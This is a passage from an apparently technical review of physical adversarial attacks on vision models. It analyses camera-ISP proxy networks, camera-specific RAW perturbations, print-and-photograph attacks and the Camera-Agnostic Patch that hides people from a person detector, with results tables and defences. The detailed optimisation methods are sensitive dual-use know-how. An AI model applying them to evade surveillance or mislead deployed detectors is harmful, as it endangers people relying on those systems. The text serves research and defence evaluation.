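But the hypothesis is too simple in three ways. First, one-step perturbations survived much better than iterative ones, although both can change neighbouring pixels in opposite directions, so strength and dependence on one exact image must matter as well as fineness. Second, noise did substantial damage in 2016, even though it covers detail without removing it. Third, projected size overlaps with blur and resampling. A patch that covers fewer pixels takes up less of the picture, and it also loses its smaller shapes to the same averaging that removes a small-norm perturbation at close range. No experiment in the table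 separates these two effects of distance.

### Problems with the evidence

Most of the studies change one effect at a time, so they do not measure how effects combine. Even the large simulation in *AdvScene*, with 2,457 views per scene, goes through nine camera settings one by one. Suppose a perturbation needs half its original contrast to work, blur leaves 70% and compression leaves 60%. The perturbation survives either effect alone, but fails under both because together they leave 42%. Two effects can also remove the same detail, and then the second does almost no further damage.

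Comparisons of capture effects often use arbitrary strengths. A wide blur will appear more destructive than JPEG compression at quality 90, but the order reverses for a slight blur and JPEG at quality 10. A ranking means little unless each effect is as strong as it would be in a real camera. Real effects are also linked, since a shorter exposure reduces motion blur but makes noise more prominent.

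Few physical experiments combine several factors systematically. The licence-plate study crossed position with lighting, but it mostly reported averages over one or the other. *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples* (2019) crossed five distances, two patch positions and two kinds of light bulb, and included a plain white patch as a control. Its camera had fixed focus, exposure and white balance, which makes the comparison cleaner but excludes the effects of automatic adjustment. The patch also stayed at the same distance from the camera while the target object moved behind it, so the experiment can't measure how a patch loses detail with distance.

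### An experiment that would rank the effects

A better experiment would test several kinds of perturbation under the same conditions and save every photograph in RAW format, so that researchers can vary the image processing and compression in software afterwards.

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Pattern | One-step small-norm; iterative small-norm; fine-textured patch; coarse patch; random pattern; unaltered print |
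| Distance | Near, middle, far |
| Light | Dim, normal, bright enough to clip |
| Motion | Still, moving |
| Image processing | Three versions, with different denoising and sharpening |
| Compression | None, JPEG quality 90, JPEG quality 50 |

The first four factors give 108 combinations. Ten photographs of each combination make 1,080 RAW files, and nine processed versions of each file make 9,720 images per object. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* found that most pixels change between consecutive photographs of the same scene, so the repeats are necessary. Extra objects would be more useful than extra repeats, since all photographs of one object share whatever is unusual about it.

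The settings should come from measurements of the intended use. For a car camera, "far" and "moving" could be the distance and amount of motion that only one picture in ten exceeds. A second print, twice as wide and twice as tall, would help to separate the effect of projected size from other effects of distance, because at 20 metres it covers as many pixels as the smaller print does at 10 metres.

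The result for each condition would be the model's error rate with the pattern minus its error rate with the unaltered print. An effect's rank would depend on how far this difference falls from the effect's mildest setting to its harshest, averaged across all combinations of the other factors. Large variation around that average would reveal effects that weaken the pattern only in combination with others.

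The two patches would also test the hypothesis about fine detail. If survival depends on how fine the pattern is, blur and JPEG compression should damage the fine-textured patch almost as much as the small-norm perturbations. If contrast matters more, both patches should survive and only the small-norm perturbations should fail.

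## Learned models of one particular camera

Few of the attacks compared so far included the camera's processing in their optimisation. An attacker who has the victim's camera, or another of the same model, can train a proxy network to imitate the camera and then optimise the perturbation through that network, even if the maker keeps the details of the image signal processor (ISP) secret.

### Training a proxy from inputs and outputs

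Tseng, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Black-box Image Processing using Differentiable Proxies*, built such networks to tune an ISP's settings, not to attack it. Their method has four steps:

1. Run RAW images through the real ISP with randomly chosen settings and save the results.
2. Train a network to predict each result from the RAW image and the settings. Each setting enters as an extra image channel with the same value at every pixel.
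3. Freeze the network and adjust the settings by gradient descent until its output resembles a reference photograph.
4. Enter the new settings into the real ISP and check the pictures.

For the ARM Mali C71, a hardware ISP, Tseng and colleagues sampled 5,000 combinations of settings. For one data set, they applied them all to a single RAW image of a test chart. For another, they applied one combination to each of 5,000 patches from low-light phone photographs. The network was a U-Net, which shrinks an image in several steps, enlarges it again and uses shortcuts to carry fine detail across.

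Tuning an ISP's settings requires a less detailed and less accurate gradient than an attack does. Tseng and colleagues needed only one derivative per setting. They averaged the gradient over all pixels of that setting's channel, so errors at individual pixels could cancel. An attacker needs a separate derivative for every pixel. A single chart image may be enough training data when only the settings change, but an attack changes the image, so its proxy must be trained on data that shows how the ISP responds to small changes in the input.

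### Why a good-looking proxy can give bad gradients

Let $h$ be the real ISP, $\tilde h$ its proxy and $f$ the classifier. For a RAW image $x$ and a target label $t$, the attacker follows the gradient

$$\nabla_x\mathcal L = J_{\tilde h}(x)^{\top}\;\nabla_y\mathcal L\big(f(y),t\big)\Big|_{y=\tilde h(x)}$$

where the matrix $J_{\tilde h}$ contains the derivative of every output value with respect to every input value. Ordinary training compares the outputs of $h$ and $\tilde h$ and ignores this matrix.

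A proxy can reproduce an ISP's output accurately and still get its slope wrong. Suppose the real ISP raises the output by one level for each level of input, and the proxy does the same but adds a sine wave with an amplitude of one level and a period of four levels. The proxy's PSNR would be about 51 dB, and nobody would see the difference. But the sine wave's slope varies between −1.57 and +1.57, so the proxy's total slope varies between −0.57 and 2.57 and has the wrong sign for 28% of brightness values. Similarly, in Reich's JPEG experiments, a Fourier series produced accurate pictures but weak attacks.

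A proxy can also miss camera behaviour that hardly affects ordinary photographs. Suppose the real denoiser removes faint one-pixel stripes and the proxy lets them through. Few photographs contain such stripes, so the mistake adds almost nothing to the training loss. But an optimiser may put most of the perturbation into those stripes because they appear to work when tested through the proxy.

Accuracy on perturbed images helps with both problems. If no output value of the proxy is wrong by more than $E$, for the original image and for every perturbed version of it, then for any allowed change $\delta$

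$$\big|\,[\tilde h(x+\delta)-\tilde h(x)]-[h(x+\delta)-h(x)]\,\big|\le 2E$$

The proxy with the ripple would therefore overestimate or underestimate the effect of a 16-level change by at most two levels, even though its slope at a single point can be badly wrong.

Research on other kinds of surrogate model fits this reasoning. *TVRN* (2026), a method for rescaling video before compression, uses a network in place of a non-differentiable video codec. The paper compared the network's gradients with numerical estimates and found that the limit on the gradient error roughly followed the output error near each input. Adding more noise to the gradients made the final compression steadily worse.

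*Learning Surrogates via Deep Embedding* (2020) warns against training on too narrow a set of examples. A surrogate trained only on local data had accurate outputs but useless gradients, while one trained on a mixture of local and global data did well on both.

Another remedy is to train on the derivatives themselves. *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks* (2017) adds a penalty for errors in the network's derivatives, which improved results most when data were scarce. A black-box ISP doesn't supply derivatives, but two runs give an estimate in one direction $u$:

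$$J_h(x)\,u\approx\frac{h(x+\eta u)-h(x)}{\eta}$$

with a small step $\eta$. One direction per image may be enough. *DeepLight* (2026), a network that predicts how light spreads through tissue, had more accurate derivatives after training with one sampled direction for each image. *Locality-aware Surrogates for Gradient-based Black-box Optimization* (2025) also reports better optimisation with a loss designed to match gradients. These results come from outside camera attacks, and sensor noise or rounding would make small differences between two camera outputs harder to measure.

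### Retraining the proxy on perturbed images

Phan and colleagues applied the proxies of Tseng and colleagues to adversarial examples. They added bilinear demosaicing as a fixed first layer, so the U-Net received a colour picture and had to learn only the remaining processing. This made training more stable and the proxy more accurate. They trained the proxy on 4,200 images to minimise the $L_1$ error, the average absolute difference between its output and the real output, and used another 500 images for validation.

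They also considered estimating gradients directly from the real ISP, but this takes a few thousand runs per image, at about three seconds each. With 3,000 runs, one image would take two and a half hours. Running the ISP once on each of the 4,700 images used to train the proxy network would take about four hours, and the trained network could then calculate as many gradients as the attacker wanted.

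The first proxy produced pictures that looked like the real ISP's output, but perturbations optimised through it often failed on the hardware. Phan and colleagues therefore retrained it into what they call a local proxy:

1. Take the images to be attacked and choose a random target label and a random perturbation limit.
2. Optimise a perturbation through the existing proxy.
3. Run the perturbed RAW image through the real ISP and save the result.
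4. Repeat this several times per image and continue training the proxy on the new pairs.

The new pairs train the network on how the real ISP processes the patterns that an optimiser tends to produce, including those that exploit the proxy's mistakes. The original images remain in the training set, so the network also learns how the ISP's output differs between clean and perturbed images. This difference contains some of the information that a measured derivative would provide.

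Phan and colleagues report in their supplement that retraining raised the success rate by more than 12% at every perturbation size on both hardware ISPs. For up to 90% of images, the classifier's confidence on the local proxy's output was within 0.1 of its confidence on the real chip's output. This is better evidence than visual similarity, because it tests the pictures on the model under attack. But the proxy had already trained on the images it then helped to attack, so the comparison doesn't show how well it would work on a new scene.

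### Misleading one camera and sparing another

Phan and colleagues then looked for perturbations that would mislead one ISP and leave the others unaffected, with the same classifier behind all of them. With a local proxy $\hat h$ for the target and $\hat h_i$ for each ISP to be spared, they minimised

$$\mathcal L\big(f(\hat h(x+\delta)),\,t\big)+\sum_i\lambda_i\,\mathcal L\big(f(\hat h_i(x+\delta)),\,f(h_i(x))\big)\qquad\text{with }\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

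The first term pushes the target camera towards the wrong label $t$. The second compares the classifier's probabilities for each spared camera before and after the perturbation. It is smallest when they are identical, so minimising it helps preserve the confidence scores as well as the label. Phan and colleagues gave all terms equal weight. With the original proxies, this objective did not reach a high success rate even for large perturbations.

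The researchers tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet validation images. A monitor displayed each image, and a machine-vision camera photographed it in RAW. The image signal processors (ISPs) were two hardware chips, the ARM Mali C71 and the Movidius Myriad 2, and two simple software versions. One software version only adjusts the white balance and demosaics, and the other adds a bilateral filter. Software then shrank each processed image to 224×224 pixels for a ResNet-101 classifier, which the researchers had fine-tuned on ISP outputs.

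Phan and colleagues added the perturbation to the RAW data after capture, which they call a physical ISP attack. The photographs and chips were real, but the perturbation never passed through a lens or sensor, so an attacker would need access to the data between the sensor and the ISP.

The perturbation could change each RAW value by up to 2,000 on a 16-bit scale, about 3% of the range. With a tone curve of exponent 1/2.2 and no other processing, that would become a change on the 0–255 scale of about 8 levels in a mid-grey area but up to 52 in black. An ISP's treatment of shadows can therefore matter a great deal. In one example, the Mali C71 suppressed the perturbation in a black area while the other ISPs did not.

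In the table below, the first figure in each cell is for the ordinary one-term attack and the second is for the two-term objective. When the tested ISP is the intended target, both figures are the share of images that received the chosen label. Otherwise, they are transfer rates, which count any wrong label.

| Perturbation made for | Myriad 2 | Mali C71 | Bilateral-filter ISP | Demosaicing-only ISP |
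|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myriad 2 | 93.5% → 92.2% | 28.4% → 4.3% | 31.3% → 0.0% | 39.7% → 0.0% |
| Mali C71 | 34.3% → 4.8% | 94.4% → 93.8% | 14.5% → 0.0% | 18.7% → 0.0% |
| Bilateral-filter ISP | 29.8% → 4.7% | 18.9% → 4.5% | 97.3% → 97.3% | 94.3% → 0.0% |
| Demosaicing-only ISP | 25.2% → 4.8% | 23.3% → 4.2% | 40.4% → 0.0% | 98.2% → 98.2% |

Perturbations made by modelling only the demosaicing step caused any error in just 23% to 25% of cases on the two chips, while those made with the matching proxy produced the chosen label in more than 93%. This is strong evidence that the rest of the ISP matters for small perturbations in RAW data.

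Perturbations made for the software ISP with the bilateral filter worked in 94.3% of cases on the software ISP without it, but the rate in the other direction was only 40.4%. This is probably because a perturbation strong enough to survive denoising also works when there is no denoiser, whereas the filter removes part of a perturbation designed without it. An attacker who is unsure whether a camera denoises its pictures should therefore probably assume that it does.

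The two-term objective lowered the hardware success rates only slightly and reduced transfer to at most 4.8%. Under a stricter measure, which also requires the other cameras' confidence to change by no more than 0.15, success was 87.6% for the Myriad 2 and 88.9% for the Mali C71. But the optimisation included every camera that the attack was meant not to fool, so a fifth ISP, absent from the objective, might still produce the same error as the target.

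*ISPCloak* describes such camera-specific attacks as the opposite of methods like the Camera-Agnostic Patch, which simulates an ISP to help a pattern work in the real world.

### Through a monitor and a lens

In a separate test, Phan and colleagues perturbed the picture on the monitor, so that the perturbation passed through the whole camera. Their proxy now imitated the path from the displayed picture through the lens, the sensor and the Mali C71 to the finished photograph. They compared a commercial Fujinon lens with a Cooke triplet, a simple three-element design that they had made in plastic, and used the same ISP for both. They limited the perturbation to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 20 levels, to make up for the contrast lost during capture.

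| Perturbation made for | Chosen label, same lens | Any wrong label, other lens |
|---|---|---|
| Fujinon | 96.7% | 41.4% |
| Cooke triplet | 95.9% | 34.3% |

These results are for the one-term attack. With the two-term objective, success was about 90% and transfer was less than 10%. Under the stricter measure, which includes the effect on the other camera, success fell to 82.6% for the Fujinon and 83.9% for the triplet.

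The perturbations contained different spatial frequencies for each lens. Phan and colleagues suggest that the attack exploits frequencies that one lens transmits better than the other, as the mathematics of blur would predict. The lenses' focal lengths also differ (12.5 mm and 25 mm), so a difference in image scale may have helped to distinguish them.

In one comparison, Phan and colleagues used the triplet and the Mali C71. Without a camera model in the optimisation, the attack produced the chosen label in 0.1% of cases, no better than picking one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels at random. With the proxy, it succeeded in up to 95% of cases under the same limit. The perturbation optimised with the proxy was also more visible and more structured.

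This is good evidence that a learned model can help a small-norm perturbation still work after it passes through a real lens and sensor. It doesn't show that a learned model is better than expectation over transformation (EOT), because the attack it was compared with ignored the camera. An attack trained with random blur, noise and colour changes would have been a harder test. The camera was also on a tripod, aligned with the centre of a monitor. Using a monitor avoided printing errors and the changing light that falls on a poster.

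*SPAA* (2020) uses a similar approach for attacks with a projector. Its network, PCNet, takes a photograph of the scene under normal light and learns how a projected picture will look to one particular camera in that scene. One part of the network learns the geometric warp between projector and camera, and the other learns the colours and shading. This division builds known physics into the network, as the demosaicing layer of Phan and colleagues does, and leaves it less to learn.

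*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) uses the straight-through estimator instead of a learned gradient, and reports success with small-norm perturbations in photographs of printouts. The estimator would also apply to the monitor test, because that test begins and ends with a colour picture. Running both methods on the same camera would show how much the learned gradient adds.

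### Learning the print-and-photograph step

Jan, Messou and colleagues (2019), in *Connecting the Digital and Physical World*, trained one network to imitate a printer and a camera together. They printed 200 ImageNet images on a Canon inkjet printer, photographed them with an iPhone 6s and used the pairs to train two image-translation networks. Both are generative adversarial networks, in which a generator $p$ makes simulated photographs and a second network $C$ learns to tell them from real ones:

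$$\mathbb E_{x^V}\big[\log C(x^V)\big]+\mathbb E_x\big[\log\big(1-C(p(x))\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a digital image and $x^V$ is a real photograph of a print. Training adjusts the generator to lower this value and $C$ to raise it. The first network, pix2pix, adds a penalty for pixel differences, so it needs well-aligned pairs of digital images and photographs. The second, cycleGAN, trains another generator to turn the simulated photograph back into the original, and doesn't need pairs.

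Pix2pix needed few training examples. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, its output scored 0.37 against real photographs after training on 50 pairs, 0.45 after 200 and 0.46 after 300. The low final score shows that the imitation was far from exact.

Their attack, called D2P, uses the network differently from Phan and colleagues. It first converts the clean image $X$ into a simulated photograph $p(X)$. It then applies EOT to find a perturbation for that picture, adds the two together and prints the result:

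$$\min_\delta\ \mathbb E_{\tau\sim T}\Big[\mathcal L\big(f(\tau(p(X)+\delta)),t\big)\Big]+c\,\|\delta\|_p$$

where $\tau$ is a random geometric change. The perturbation $\delta$ never passes through the network, so the network supplies a new starting picture and no gradient. The limit of 30 levels also applies to the difference from $p(X)$, so the printed picture can differ more than that from the original image.

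Jan and colleagues reasoned that a picture loses most of its detail the first time someone prints and photographs it, so a picture that already resembles a photograph should change less in the next round. They put 30 images through four rounds. Similarity to the original fell from 1.00 to 0.69, 0.54, 0.49 and 0.42, which supports the idea. The squared error gives weaker support, because the second and third rounds each added almost as much error as the first. Both measures compare each round's result with the original image rather than the previous result, so neither directly measures how much a single round changed the picture.

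The main test used 102 other images and the Inception v3 classifier. The target was always the label that the classifier considered least likely. All attacks succeeded on every digital image. Photographs taken from the front gave these results:

| Attack | Target label ranked first | Original label ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method, 30 levels | 0% | 69% |
| Basic iterative method, 70 levels | 1% | 45% |
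| RP2 | 55% | 17% |
| EOT | 78% | 3% |
| D2P with a real photograph as the starting picture | 84% | 2% |
| D2P with cycleGAN | 85% | 0% |
| D2P with pix2pix | 91% | 0% |

The digital-to-physical gap was therefore 22 points for EOT and 9 for D2P with pix2pix. However, EOT in this comparison used only changes in scale, rotation and position. Athalye and colleagues had also simulated changes in brightness, colour and noise, which might have reduced EOT's gap.

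More realistic starting pictures did not make the attack stronger. CycleGAN's pictures were closer to real photographs than pix2pix's on a measure of perceived difference (0.28 against 0.38, where lower is closer), but they gave a weaker attack. A real photograph, the most realistic starting picture possible, also gave a weaker attack than pix2pix's pictures. The margin is only six or seven images out of 102, so chance may explain it. Jan and colleagues suggest that the networks remove some features of the original object, which makes the picture easier to attack. If so, part of the benefit comes from weakening the evidence for the correct label, not from imitating the printer and camera. A test with blurred or faded starting pictures would help to separate the two effects.

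Jan and colleagues also changed one condition at a time. The figures show how often the target label ranked first:

| Condition | D2P with pix2pix | EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 91% | 78% |
| Print turned by 45° | 62% | 33% |
| Android phone instead of iPhone | 90% | 68% |
| Xerox laser printer instead of Canon inkjet | 97% | 91% |
| Xception classifier | 54% | 45% |
| MobileNet classifier | 37% | 21% |
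| ResNet classifier | 35% | 17% |

D2P kept its lead in every condition, including angled views absent from the network's training data. But the lead shrank to six points with the higher-resolution laser printer. The better printer improved EOT's result by 13 points, as much as the learned model had in the original set-up. One extra phone and one extra printer are too few to show that the method works across devices in general.

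### Conditions that the learned models keep fixed

The tests differ in where the perturbation enters and in what changes between training and testing.

| Test | Where the perturbation enters | What the network imitates | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues, ISP | RAW data after capture | ISP | Four ISPs |
| Phan and colleagues, optics | Picture on a monitor | Monitor, lens, sensor and ISP | Two lenses |
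| Jan and colleagues | Print | Printer, paper and phone | Angle, one other phone, one other printer, three other classifiers |

None of these tests varied the lighting. In Phan and colleagues' tests, the one-term perturbations usually failed on other cameras. The exceptions were those made for the bilateral-filter ISP, which nearly always worked on the demosaicing-only ISP too. A proxy trained under one set of conditions also learns only one version of the camera's automatic adjustments.

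The network's design also limits what it can reproduce. Phan and colleagues used a U-Net with three downsampling steps. If it has two 3×3 convolutions at each scale, like the original U-Net, each output pixel depends on an area only about 100 pixels wide, while their sensor records 1,920×1,200 pixels. Such a network can't calculate the average colour or brightness of the whole frame, so it can't reproduce automatic adjustments that depend on those averages.

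The setting channels of Tseng and colleagues offer a possible solution. An attacker could give the proxy gain and white balance as extra inputs, train it on many combinations of these settings, and sample combinations at random during EOT. The proxy would then represent one camera under many conditions, but it would need more training data.

An easier option is to recalibrate for each location. The colour correction in *TRAP* needs only a photographed chart, and it brought simulated patches visibly closer to real ones. But it corrects only colour, so it gives the optimiser no information about which details the lens will blur or the denoiser will remove.

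## Patterns optimised for cameras not known in advance

An attacker who hangs a poster in a public place can't choose which cameras will photograph it. A learned model of one camera is little help, because the perturbations that Phan and colleagues made for one image signal processor (ISP) usually failed on the others. The attacker can instead optimise the pattern over a range of camera settings, for either the best average result or the best result under the worst setting.

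### Average and worst case

Let $S(p,\theta)$ measure how well a pattern $p$ misleads the model when the camera uses the settings $\theta$. Expectation over transformation (EOT) maximises the average over random settings, while the worst-case approach maximises the lowest value:

$$\max_p\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim T}\big[S(p,\theta)\big]\qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_p\ \min_{\theta}\ S(p,\theta)$$

Suppose there are two camera settings. Pattern A succeeds in 100% of photographs under the first and 40% under the second, while pattern B succeeds in 65% under both. If the settings are equally common, A has the better average (70% against 65%) and B the better worst case (65% against 40%). If nine cameras in ten use the first setting, A's average rises to 94%. Optimising for the average is therefore the better choice when the attacker knows how common each setting is. Optimising for the worst case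 requires only a list or range of possible settings, but a single unrealistic setting in that range can determine the design.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, connect the two approaches. They divide the transformations into $K$ types and give each a weight $w_i$, with weights that are never negative and sum to 1:

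$$\min_\delta\ \max_w\ \sum_{i=1}^K w_i F_i(\delta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{i=1}^K\Big(w_i-\frac1K\Big)^2$$

Here $F_i$ is the attack's average loss under type $i$, and a lower loss means a stronger attack. The inner maximisation shifts weight towards the types where the attack is weakest. The second term pulls the weights towards equality, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly. With two types and losses of 0.8 and 0.4, the weights are 0.52 and 0.48 at $\gamma=10$, 0.7 and 0.3 at $\gamma=1$, and 1 and 0 at $\gamma=0.4$ or below.

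Without the second term, all the weight goes to the single worst type of transformation. It can then jump from one type to another between steps, which makes the optimisation unstable. Wang and colleagues report that their method improved on equal weighting by 9.39% on average for attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of very small images. The transformations were digital, so this doesn't show a benefit for photographs. The final weights are still useful in practice because they show which transformations weaken the pattern most.

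*Defense-guided Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2020) applies the same idea to the strength of each transformation. One version averages the loss over random strengths, and the other picks the strength at which the attack currently does worst.

### The Camera-Agnostic Patch

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, optimised a patch against worst-case settings of the camera's image signal processor (ISP). Their Camera-Agnostic Patch (CAP) hides the person carrying it from a YOLOv5 detector.

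They first trained a proxy network to imitate an ISP with adjustable settings. An open-source ISP simulator produced 2,270 training pairs by processing pictures from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, under different settings. The proxy is a U-Net that receives a picture and six settings, each scaled to between 0 and 1. Four settings control colour and tone: gamma, the colour correction matrix, brightness and contrast, and hue and saturation. The other two control denoising, one for non-local means, which averages areas that look alike, and one for a spatial filter.

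The patch and the settings then compete:

$$\max_{p}\ \min_{\theta\in[0,1]^6}\ \mathcal L\Big(g\big(\mathrm{paste}(x,\,\tilde h(p,\theta))\big),\,y\Big)$$

where $\tilde h$ is the proxy, $g$ the detector, $x$ a picture of people, $y$ the correct boxes and $\mathcal L$ the detector's error. The optimisation takes 20 steps that change the patch to increase the error, with the settings fixed. It then takes 20 steps that change the settings to reduce the error, with the patch fixed, and repeats the cycle. Each round therefore confronts the patch with settings chosen to defeat its current version.

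Gradient descent may find only a local minimum over the settings, so the patch may not be optimised against the worst case. The method also omits the stability term that Wang and colleagues added, which their proof of convergence requires.

### The test with six cameras

Wei and colleagues tested six printed patches with a Sony camera, a Canon camera and four phones. Two patches came from earlier attacks, AdvPatch and T-SEA, and one was random noise. The other three were the full CAP and two simplified versions of it. The first had no ISP model. The second kept the model but drew its settings at random, which amounts to EOT over the ISP.

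One person carried the patch and another stood nearby without one. In each of four sessions, every camera took five photographs of each patch, for a total of 20 per patch from each camera and 120 per patch across all cameras. Attack success rate (ASR) is one minus the ratio of correct detections with the patch to correct detections without it. An attack counted as failed even if the detection box covered only half of the person's body.

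| Patch | Sony | Canon | iPhone | Redmi | Huawei | Samsung | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| T-SEA | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| AdvPatch | 20% | 35% | 0% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 17.5% |
| CAP without ISP model | 55% | 70% | 60% | 75% | 85% | 75% | 70.0% |
| CAP with random settings | 75% | 65% | 70% | 70% | 80% | 50% | 68.3% |
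| Full CAP (worst-case settings) | 95% | 95% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 95% | 95.8% |

Adding the ISP model with random settings did not raise mean success. Success rose on two cameras and fell on four. The worst-case search raised mean success by 27.5 points compared with random settings, and the full patch did best on every camera.

The mean rates are less precise than 120 photographs would suggest. The five photographs from one camera in one session share the same person, print and place, and probably almost the same pose and light. *AdvScene* found that the success of a fixed patch depends heavily on viewpoint and distance, so photographs that share these conditions will tend to succeed or fail together. If each group of five were worth only one independent photograph, the effective number would be 24. The 95% intervals, calculated with Wilson's formula for proportions, are:

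| Patch | Successes | If all 120 are independent | If only 24 are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ISP model | 84 of 120 | 61–77% | 50–84% |
| Random settings | 82 of 120 | 60–76% | 48–83% |
| Worst-case settings | 115 of 120 | 91–98% | 80–99% |

Even the 24 groups are not fully independent, because the cameras shared the same four sessions. The advantage of the worst-case patch is probably too large to be explained by chance variation among photographs. The comparison between random settings and no ISP model is much less certain. Even if all the photographs are treated as independent, the data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 13 points to a gain of about 10.

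These intervals also do not account for differences between optimisation runs. The physical test used one patch per method, and a second run from another starting point might have produced a noticeably better or worse patch, as may have happened with the superpixel patches of Bagley and colleagues. Printing and testing several patches per method, each from a separate run, would show how much of the 27.5 points comes from the method.

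### How much the camera matters

Wei and colleagues argue that existing attacks work inconsistently across cameras. In one scene, AdvPatch hid the person carrying it from the detector only in the picture taken with the Samsung camera, while the detector's confidence in the person without a patch stayed fairly stable across all six cameras.

The ASR table gives weaker support. If a patch succeeded 70% of the time on every camera, success rates measured from 20 independent photographs per camera would still have a standard deviation of about 10 points. The observed standard deviation is 11 points for the version without an ISP model and 10 for the one with random settings, so chance alone could explain the differences between cameras. AdvPatch's rates vary somewhat more than chance would predict (12 points against 8.5).

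A single scene can give a misleading comparison between cameras. In one example, a person carried the patch optimised without an ISP model. The detector missed them in the iPhone picture but found them in the Redmi picture with a confidence of 0.92. Over 20 photographs, however, the same patch did better on the Redmi (75%) than on the iPhone (60%). Photographing a fixed scene repeatedly with each camera would separate the effect of the camera from ordinary variation between shots.

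The full patch may also be stronger in general, not just more tolerant of cameras. On digital test images without any ISP simulation, the detector's average precision was 85.0% with no attack, 52.8% with the patch made without an ISP model, 45.5% with random settings and 37.7% with the full method. The worst-case search therefore improved the patch even without a camera, possibly because it forces a larger margin past the detector's decision boundary, which would help against almost any disturbance. Random settings also helped on the digital images, but that gain did not appear in the photographs.

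Wei and colleagues did not run a useful control, which would repeat the worst-case search with simple changes in brightness, contrast and blur in place of the ISP network. If the resulting patch also reached about 95%, the benefit would come from worst-case optimisation and not from imitating an ISP.

### Do ISPs weaken patches?

Wei and colleagues say that ISP processing inherently weakens attacks, and cite *All You Need is RAW* in support. This belief led them to treat the ISP as a defender in the optimisation. Their own digital test points the other way. They applied four different ISP settings to test images containing 855 people and measured the ASR of eight attacks and a random-noise patch. These are five of the nine rows:

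| Patch | Original image | ISP 1 | ISP 2 | ISP 3 | ISP 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 7.3% | 14.9% | 11.0% | 10.9% | 8.5% |
| AdvPatch | 19.7% | 38.3% | 30.4% | 28.2% | 22.9% |
| AdvT-shirt | 14.6% | 21.9% | 18.8% | 21.2% | 14.1% |
| T-SEA | 44.5% | 53.0% | 52.7% | 44.7% | 47.4% |
| CAP | 54.4% | 64.5% | 73.8% | 57.4% | 68.2% |

Across the eight attacks, the attack success rate rose in 31 of 32 comparisons with the original image. The exception was AdvT-shirt under ISP 4, where it fell by half a point.

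The random-noise patch also became more "successful" under every ISP setting, by 4 points on average. It contains no pattern designed to mislead the detector, so this suggests that the processing makes people harder to detect, at least when a patch covers part of them. This probably explains some of the increase for the real attacks. However, each of the eight rose by more than 4 points on average, including AdvPatch by 10 and CAP by 12, so the ISP settings apparently did not weaken the patterns, even after allowing for the detector's own errors.

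The worst-case search doesn't contradict this. It looks for settings that weaken the patch and may well find some, but that doesn't mean a typical ISP weakens it. The test pictures had already been through a real camera's processing, so the simulated ISPs processed them a second time. The results therefore show the effect of changing a finished picture's colour, tone and noise reduction, which is only part of the processing between a sensor and a file.

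Average precision overstates how well T-SEA hides people. T-SEA reduced average precision on the original images to 21.2%, far below CAP's 37.7%, but hid fewer people than CAP did. The T-SEA patch causes the detector to draw many extra boxes, and these false detections lower average precision even when the detector still finds the person. In the photographs, T-SEA hid the person carrying it in only one of 120 cases.

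CAP's digital ASR of 54.4% and physical ASR of 95.8% can't be compared to measure the digital-to-physical gap either, because the two tests used different confidence thresholds. The digital test kept every box with a confidence above 0.001, while the physical test used a threshold of 0.25. A person detected with a confidence of 0.1 therefore counts as found in the digital test but hidden in the physical test.

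### What the simulated ISP leaves out

During optimisation, only the patch passes through the proxy, and the software then pastes it into an unchanged picture. A real camera processes the person and the background along with the patch. Suppose a grey area of the patch has the same brightness as the shirt next to it. A darker tone curve in a real camera darkens both, so they still match. The simulation darkens only the patch, which creates an edge that no camera would produce.

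Automatic white balance and local tone mapping calculate their corrections from the scene, so a proxy that receives only the patch can't reproduce them. The colour changes it applies resemble printing errors or uneven light on the patch as much as differences between cameras. These changes may still help in practice, because both problems also occur in real photographs, but the improvement is then harder to attribute to the ISP.

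The order of the steps also weakens the simulated denoising. The patch is 300 pixels wide when it enters the proxy, but the digital tests scale it to one fifth of the person's height, which is 60 pixels on a person 300 pixels tall. A filter that blends areas five pixels wide in the original patch then affects areas only one pixel wide in the picture. A real camera denoises the patch when it is already small in the image, so its filter can remove shapes that are much larger relative to the patch. Pasting the patch first and then processing the whole picture would correct both this problem and the mismatch with the background.

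Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation leaves out exposure time, aperture and ISO, and say a complete differentiable simulator is hard to build. CAP's optimisation therefore doesn't link low light to heavier noise or a long exposure to motion blur. In their presentation of the work, they list a simulated lens, industrial cameras and newer detectors as future steps. Security systems often use industrial cameras, so these may matter more than extra phones for an attack meant to evade surveillance.

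### Defences

JPEG compression did not protect the detector. It reduced the full patch's physical ASR only from 95.8% to 93.3%, and it made the two simplified patches much more effective:

| Defence | Without ISP model | Random settings | Full CAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 68.3% | 95.8% |
| JPEG | 90.8% | 89.2% | 93.3% |
| SAC | 70.0% | 68.3% | 95.8% |
| Detector retrained on patches without ISP model | 0.0% | 4.2% | 1.7% |
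| Detector retrained on patches with random settings | 5.8% | 0.0% | 10.8% |
| Detector retrained on full CAP | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |

The JPEG row weakens the case for worst-case optimisation. Before compression, the full patch succeeded in 31 more photographs than the version without an ISP model. After compression, which is an ordinary stage of the capture chain, the difference was only three.

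Wei and colleagues don't explain the rise. The detector may have found many carriers of the simplified patches with confidence just above the threshold, so a slight loss of quality was enough to hide them. JPEG seems less likely to have caused the rise by weakening detection in general, because on digital images it changed average precision by less than one point, with or without a patch. The table of defences doesn't include results for photographs of a random-noise patch after JPEG, which would have helped to settle the question.

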